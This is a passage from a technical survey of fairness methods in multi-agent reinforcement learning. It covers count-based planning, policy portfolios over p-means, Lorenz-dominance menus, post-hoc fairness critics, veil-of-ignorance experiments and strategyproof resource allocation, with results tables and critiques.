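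For large problems, both papers train a neural network on the share of users in each state. The network outputs a priority for each combination of state and action, and a sampling procedure assigns actions by priority within the resource limits. The network's size does not depend on the number of users. In the 2024 experiments, a network trained on 10 machines performed about as well with up to 100 machines as networks trained separately for each number of machines. The table gives GGF scores for five machines under two cost structures, with weights that halve at each rank.

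| Method | Exponential costs | Quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 13.77 | 15.91 |
| Count-based network, trained on two to five machines | 13.28 | 15.86 |
| Count-based network, trained on five machines | 12.96 | 15.87 |
| Ordinary network | 12.83 | 14.73 |
| Whittle index, a standard scheduling rule | 12.47 | 15.86 |
| Replace each machine in turn | 11.87 | 14.64 |

Replacing the machines in turn gives each an equal share of the resource but wastes replacements on machines in good condition.

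The 2026 study tested the count-based network on a map of 15 New York taxi zones. The network scored higher than one-step dispatch on platform revenue plus driver welfare, by 18.9% with 60 taxis and 19.7% with 300. The time to choose the taxis' actions rose from 2.9 to 6.7 milliseconds. Neither paper tested thousands of users.

The reduction is no longer exact when users differ, for example if some drivers work only at night. Tu and colleagues suggest counting users separately within each type, but the planner must then decide how to balance the types. In the delivery problem, residents of the sparse and dense districts would be different types, so the main conflict would remain.

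### What each method needs to know

| Method | Information about users | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| FEN | The mean reward, exact or estimated | Every agent |
| SOTO | Neighbours' estimated returns and, in training, other agents' advantages | Every agent |
| α-fair HATRPO and HAPPO | The full state and, in training, every agent's estimated return and advantage | Every agent for the state, the training program for the rest |
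| GIFF | Every user's total so far and the value of each option to them | Central arbitrator |
| Count-based planning | The number of users in each state | Central planner |

The amount of communication varies widely. Suppose 100 agents occupy a 10 × 10 grid and each serves one user. A SOTO agent with four neighbours sends eight numbers per step during training if it communicates only with them, and more than 100 if it shares its advantages with everyone. With gossip, information takes 18 rounds to cross the grid from corner to corner, so a FEN agent sends at least 72 numbers for each new estimate of the mean.

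Nikolíc and colleagues keep communication low in a system for thousands of agents that choose among fixed plans instead of learning policies. The agents pass along running sums of their costs and squared costs, which are enough to calculate the variance without sharing each agent's cost.

GIFF can also work without the other agents' values if each agent assumes that the others value an option as it does. This assumption is reasonable for similar taxis but not for users with very different needs. In the full version, which uses the other agents' values, an agent with a separate owner could gain priority by overstating how much it values a trip, and GIFF has no check against this.

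## Who chooses the fairness criterion

Every training method described so far requires someone to choose a criterion before training begins. Usually an engineer picks a welfare function and its parameters. In the running example, that choice determines whether user 2 gets 1 unit (under the total) or 4.5 (under maximin).

Fixing one criterion makes the system simpler to train and lets the company publish a rule that outsiders can hold it to. But few engineers have a good reason to prefer one exponent or set of weights to another, and the people affected would find it hard to judge a formula. The alternative is to prepare several policies and let somebody else compare how each would affect every user.

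### A portfolio for every p-mean

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, 2025) build such a menu for the p-means, which range from the average return (p = 1) through Nash welfare (p = 0) to maximin (p = −∞). A set of policies is a *portfolio* with approximation factor c if, for every p in that range, some policy in the set reaches a fraction c of the best possible score.

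In the running example of four policies, a portfolio containing only P3 has a factor of 0.85. P3 does worst relative to the best policy at p = 1, where its average of 5.5 is 85% of P1's 6.5. Adding P2 to the portfolio raises the factor to 0.89, and adding P4 as well raises it to 0.96.

A few policies can cover infinitely many criteria because a p-mean never falls when p rises. If a policy scores 5 at one value of p, it scores at least 5 at every higher value. With c = 0.9, it is therefore good enough at any higher value where the best possible score is at most 5/0.9, or about 5.56. The algorithm uses this fact as follows:

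1. It starts at p₀ = −ln n / ln(1/c), where n is the number of users. The best policy there also covers everything from p₀ down to maximin. With two users and c = 0.9, p₀ is about −6.6.
2. It finds the best policy for the current p and adds it to the portfolio.
3. It searches, by repeated halving, for a higher p up to which this policy is still good enough.
4. It moves to that p and repeats the process until it reaches 1.

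Each move except possibly the last raises the best score by at least a fixed percentage, and the score can't rise by more than a factor of κ, the ratio of the largest reward to the smallest. The portfolio's size is therefore at most proportional to ln κ / ln(1/c), however many users there are. For κ = 100, this expression is about 44 when c = 0.9 and about 7 when c = 0.5.

The theorem assumes that every reward is positive, so it doesn't cover a dispatcher that gives every user zero reward when it refuses a request. But the argument about size depends only on the ratio of the highest achievable average to the highest achievable minimum. This ratio is 1.44 in the running example, and it is finite whenever at least one policy gives every user some reward.

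Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on three problems: a taxi with four routes, aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and phone calls to women in a maternal health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian charity. Health workers there can call only a few of the women each week. In each problem, the algorithm chose from a finite set of policies that the researchers had already trained. The table shows each portfolio's approximation factor.

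| Policies in portfolio | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.994 | – |
| 7 | – | 1.000 | – |
| 8 | – | – | 0.87 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.99 |

The factor for the taxi drops from 0.97 to 0.87 when the portfolio grows from three policies to eight, although adding policies should not lower it. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exactly optimal policies.

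The search also takes a lot of computation if every new p requires a new training run. The algorithm solved 69 optimisation problems to find the seven health policies and 144 to find the ten taxi policies. Another version solves only one problem per policy, each time halving the range of p that seems worst covered. It reached 0.990 with seven health policies and 0.92 with ten taxi policies. Picking values of p at random worked nearly as well for two disaster policies (0.890), but never got above 0.67 in the taxi problem.

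The guarantee applies to scores, and policies with similar scores can treat a user very differently. P2 reaches 94% of P3's Nash welfare, measured as the geometric mean, so a portfolio with a factor of 0.9 could include P2 and leave out P3, even though User 2 gets 2.5 units under P2 and 4 under P3. The portfolio also contains only policies chosen using some p-mean, so a designer who wants a guaranteed minimum may not find a suitable policy in it.

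For the health programme, Kim and colleagues present a portfolio of three policies as bar charts showing how much each age group and education level benefits. Staff can compare these charts without knowing what p means.

### Lorenz dominance

Another way to make a menu is to keep only the Pareto-optimal policies that are also Lorenz-optimal. Lorenz dominance, described in the section on training, compares Lₖ, the sum of the k lowest returns, for every k. For example, (3, 9) has sums of 3 and 12, and (10, 1) has sums of 1 and 11, so (3, 9) *Lorenz-dominates* (10, 1), although neither Pareto-dominates the other.

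A Lorenz-dominated policy scores lower on the generalised Gini function than the policy that dominates it, under every set of positive, decreasing weights, so an operator can discard the dominated policy before anyone has agreed on the weights.

Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, add a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the test is. Instead of Lₖ, the test compares

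λu₍ₖ₎ + (1 − λ)Lₖ

where u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th lowest return. At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 it compares the sorted returns one by one, so (4, 2) beats (1, 3) because 2 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 3. With two users, the test removes a policy if another one raises the smaller return and lowers the larger by no more than 1 − λ times as much. Going from (9, 1) to (8, 3) costs the better-off user 1 unit and gives the other 2, so (9, 1) stays on the menu only if λ is above 0.5. Michailidis and colleagues prove that raising λ never removes a policy from the menu and that every policy on it is Pareto optimal.

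The fairness guarantee in the paper's title is weak. Michailidis and colleagues point out that the test keeps both (8, 0) and (3, 4), even at λ = 0, because (8, 0) has the higher total. The test rejects a policy only when egalitarians agree that another is better, so somebody must still choose among the policies that remain.

Their method, *Lorenz Conditioned Networks* (LCN), learns the whole menu with one network. Besides the state, the network's inputs include the operator's desired return vector and the number of steps in which to achieve it. During training, the program picks a stored run that no other stored run Lorenz-dominates, runs the network with slightly higher returns as the target, and stores the new run. It discards runs that are far from the undominated ones or too similar to others. The network then learns to imitate the actions in the remaining runs.

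The main test was planning a public transport line on grid maps of Xi'an, China (841 cells, up to 20 steps) and Amsterdam (1,645 cells, up to 10 steps). At each step, the controller extended the line to a neighbouring cell. Each user was a group of areas with similar house prices, and its reward was the share of its travel demand that the extension met. Michailidis and colleagues varied the number of groups from two to ten and compared LCN with Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), an earlier method that keeps every Pareto-optimal trade-off.

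In Xi'an, PCN produced fewer than ten policies with up to three groups but more than 60 with ten groups, while LCN always produced fewer than ten. LCN also scored higher on total return multiplied by one minus the Gini index, but that measure is a generalised Gini function, so it favours LCN. More surprisingly, LCN also covered a larger range of trade-offs with more than four groups, even though PCN is designed to cover them. Michailidis and colleagues explain that PCN has to imitate too many different runs when there are many groups. They report that LCN also scaled better in Amsterdam.

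The menu's length depends on training details as well as the fairness test. One variant of LCN guides training towards an equal split of the largest total found so far. Its menu stayed short with up to six groups, but with more groups it became almost as long as PCN's.

### One network for many weights

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives the network the weights of the generalised Gini function as an extra input. Training pairs each stored experience with randomly chosen weights. After training, an operator can enter weights of 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.9 and 0.1, and get a policy for each pair without retraining.

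The paper proves that the best policy for any such weights is also optimal for some fixed weighted sum of the users' returns, so a search can ignore policies that are not optimal for any fixed weighted sum. This holds only if the controller may randomise. For example, among the earlier deterministic policies with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), rank weights of 0.75 and 0.25 favour (4, 4), which no fixed weighted sum selects.

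The paper develops three versions of the method. The first chooses actions by their generalised Gini score. The second adds each user's accumulated rewards to the network's input but still scores only future rewards, as does the similar network by Yu and colleagues. In the paper's example, scoring only future rewards leads to the less fair of two actions.

The third version also randomises. In three simulations, one with two species, one with three kinds of resource and one with advertisements for seven products, the three versions generally scored higher on welfare than methods that ignore fairness. The third version found about 15, 36 and 51 undominated policies in them. Few committees could compare 51 policies, so an operator would still need a way to shorten the list.

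The operator also can't use the weights to favour a particular user. Since the function sorts the returns, entering 0.1 and 0.9 means the same as entering 0.9 and 0.1.

### Adjusting a policy after training

A company may already have a policy in service that it trained to maximise the total. Siddique and colleagues proposed in 2026 to leave that policy unchanged and adjust its choices with a separate network, a fairness *critic* called QFair. The method works as follows:

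1. The program runs the existing policy, with some random actions mixed in, and records every user's rewards.
2. At each step, it calculates how much the generalised Gini score of the users' running totals R has changed.
3. The critic learns to predict, for each action, the sum of these changes from then on. Its inputs are the state and the running totals.
4. In service, the controller multiplies the policy's probability for each action by a factor that depends on the critic's estimate, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

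In symbols, the new probability of action a is proportional to

π(a | s) × exp(β Q(s, R, a))

where Q is the critic's estimate, rescaled so that the estimates for the available actions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The operator sets β. At β = 0 the policy doesn't change, and a larger β gives fairness more influence. Changing the rank weights requires a new critic but not a new policy.

The critic needs the running totals because what the users have already received can change which action is best, as in the earlier two-step example.

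In the species simulation, the adjusted policies had the lowest coefficient of variation and the highest minimum of the methods tested. The results were much weaker in the crop-harvesting simulation from the section on training. The table compares ordinary policies, the same kinds of policy after adjustment ("shaped"), and policies trained on the generalised Gini function (GGF) from the start.

| Algorithm | Total, ordinary | Total, shaped | Lowest crop, ordinary | Lowest crop, shaped | Lowest crop, GGF-trained |
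|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 804 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 52.12 |
| A2C | 600 | 695 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 530 | 639 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Shaping raised PPO's total by 15% but left the worst crop with almost nothing. About 80 of the extra 104 units went to the two middle crops, and the rest went to the crop already far ahead. With weights that halve at each rank, the generalised Gini (GGF) score rose from about 47 to about 60, compared with about 80 or more for GGF-trained PPO. Siddique and colleagues call the shaped policies fair as well as efficient, but anyone who cares mainly about the worst-off crop would disagree. The higher total also shows that the original PPO policy had not maximised the total.

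This may be partly because the critic predicts what will happen if the agent goes back to the old policy after its next action. A single step towards a neglected crop then seems to have almost no benefit, because the agent would turn back. Multiplying probabilities also has little effect on actions that the old policy almost never takes. If the old policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 99% and 1%, and β = 1, the rarer action rises only to about 7%, and reaching a distant crop takes several such steps in a row.

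The paper's main theorem also does not match its aim. Siddique and colleagues say that they want to maximise the welfare of expected returns, and that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness. But the changes in step 2 add up to the final score of each run, so a critic that averages them over runs estimates expected welfare. The theorem proves this equivalence correctly, and the paper then wrongly equates the result with its stated aim.

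The stated aim requires only that the users' averages be balanced across runs, but the critic also favours an even split within each run. An operator may well prefer that, but should know which criterion the system optimises for.

### Choosing without knowing one's position

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked ordinary people to choose. The veil of ignorance is Rawls's name for not knowing one's own place in society. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small cash bonus. The four players' fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could help them. Participants chose between two principles for the assistant: help the most disadvantaged players, or maximize the total harvest, which meant helping players whose fields were already good.

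One group of participants chose before learning which field they had (the veil condition), and the other group chose afterwards. The table shows how the veil changed the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged.

| Study | Participants | Version | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Described task | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | The same, with more people | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with an avatar | 2.2 |
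| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6, for instance, would raise support from 40% to about 63%. The two largest studies are the best guide because the first study's estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6).

After the harvest, participants got a new random field and chose again, this time knowing their position. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now stood to lose by that principle, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it, 29% kept their choice with the veil and 33% without.

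Weidinger and colleagues argue that concern for fairness explains the choices better than caution does. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitude to risk. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just picked the principle about disadvantaged players is likely to mention fairness whatever their original motive.

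The experiments also offered only two extremes, like a choice between P1 and P4 in the running example, without P2 or P3. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people favoured the largest total that still guaranteed everyone a minimum, and suggest testing such mixed principles. The participants lived in the United Kingdom, and the harvest bonus was at most £1.50, so results might differ in other countries or with larger stakes.

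In the fifth study, participants saw the distributions without a description of the principle behind each, and the veil of ignorance had no detectable effect. With 235 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that a company presenting policies as charts should also explain them in words if it wants impartial answers.

### Rules that win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used people's preferences as the training objective. In an online investment game, each player could keep a sum of money or put it into a shared fund that benefited everyone. They used reinforcement learning to design a rule for dividing the fund, aiming for one that a majority would prefer to rules designed by people. The learned rule reduced the initial differences in wealth and penalised players who contributed little.

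*Deep mechanism design* (2025) explains why the problem is hard. When everybody starts with the same amount, dividing the fund in proportion to contributions works well, because people soon learn to contribute everything. Dividing it equally makes contributions fall steeply. The learned rule rewarded contributions more than proportionally and got more votes than the proportional rule.

When players start with different amounts, dividing the fund in proportion to contributions widens the gap, and the poorer majority dislikes it. Equal shares take away the richest player's reason to contribute. Suppose one player has 10 units, three have 2 each, and the fund grows by 60% before it is divided. If everyone contributes everything, the poorer players get 3.2 each under the proportional rule and 6.4 under equal shares. But under equal shares the richest player contributes 10 and gets back only 6.4.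 If that player stops contributing and the others continue, equal shares give the poorer players 2.4 each, less than the 3.2 they would get under the proportional rule.

In this game the worse-off players were the majority, so winning votes meant helping them. In the delivery problem they are the minority. If votes were proportional to requests, the dense district would outvote the sparse one by four to one, and a controller trained to win elections could neglect the sparse district as much as one trained to maximise deliveries would. Asking people to choose before they know their district would remove the dense district's advantage, but real residents already know where they live.

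### Users who misreport

Any of these criteria can fail if users gain by giving false information. A driver may exaggerate how much a trip is worth, and a customer may exaggerate how urgently they need a parcel. A rule is *strategyproof* if no user can do better by lying, whatever the others report.

Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, published such a rule for deep networks in October 2026. Tasks such as computing jobs or electric cars arrive one at a time. Each owner reports the task's value, its duration and the resources it needs, and the controller must accept or reject it at once. The aim is to maximise the total value of completed tasks. The method has two parts:

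1. A *monotone network* estimates how much more total value accepting the task would bring than rejecting it. Its structure ensures that a higher reported value can never hurt the task's chances, and that a longer duration or greater need for resources can never help them. Training can't break this property.
2. An accepted owner pays the *critical value*, the lowest reported value that the controller would have accepted for the same duration and resources.

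Suppose the critical value is 8. An owner whose task is worth 10 reports 10, pays 8 and gains 2. Reporting 100 would change nothing, since the payment doesn't depend on the reported value. An owner whose task is worth 5 could get it accepted by reporting 9, but would pay 8 and lose 3. Overstating the duration can only raise the critical value. Understating it leaves the task unfinished, and the owner still has to pay.

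The network's formula has no simple solution for the critical value, so the program finds it by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The program uses arithmetic that tracks rounding errors, since even a tiny error could make lying profitable.

In a simulation designed to need a nonlinear rule, the method achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on total value. An earlier strategyproof method with a linear rule reached 93.8%, and first come, first served reached 89.0%. In the four other simulations, at least one rival monotone method did better. For comparison, Dehghan and colleagues trained a network without the monotone structure. When that network was most exploitable, an owner could profit from lying in 43% of the situations they checked.

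In the main simulation, the payments used to keep users honest took more than 94% of the value created. If the upper bound is 100, the new method created 97.8 and the users kept less than 6. Under the linear method, payments took about a third, so the users kept about 63 of the 93.8 created. Dehghan and colleagues count payments as part of total welfare, which is reasonable if the provider spends the money on the users' behalf. If it doesn't, the users are far better off with the linear method. Returning the money directly would need care, since a refund that depends on an owner's report could make lying profitable again.

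The method maximises total value and has no fairness term. It accepted about 44% of each class of task in the main simulation, but the objective doesn't ensure this. "Value" means the most an owner would pay for the service, so somebody with an urgent need and little money counts for less than somebody with a mild preference and a large budget.

Adding priority for the worse-off is difficult because users could then gain by understating how much they benefit. The proof requires that reporting a higher value never hurt a user's chances, but under such a priority rule it can. The proof also assumes that each owner deals with the system only once, whereas most fair controllers serve the same users repeatedly and track what each has received. A dispatcher can avoid some of these problems by using its own delivery records instead of customers' reports, but those records don't show how badly each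 customer needed the parcel.
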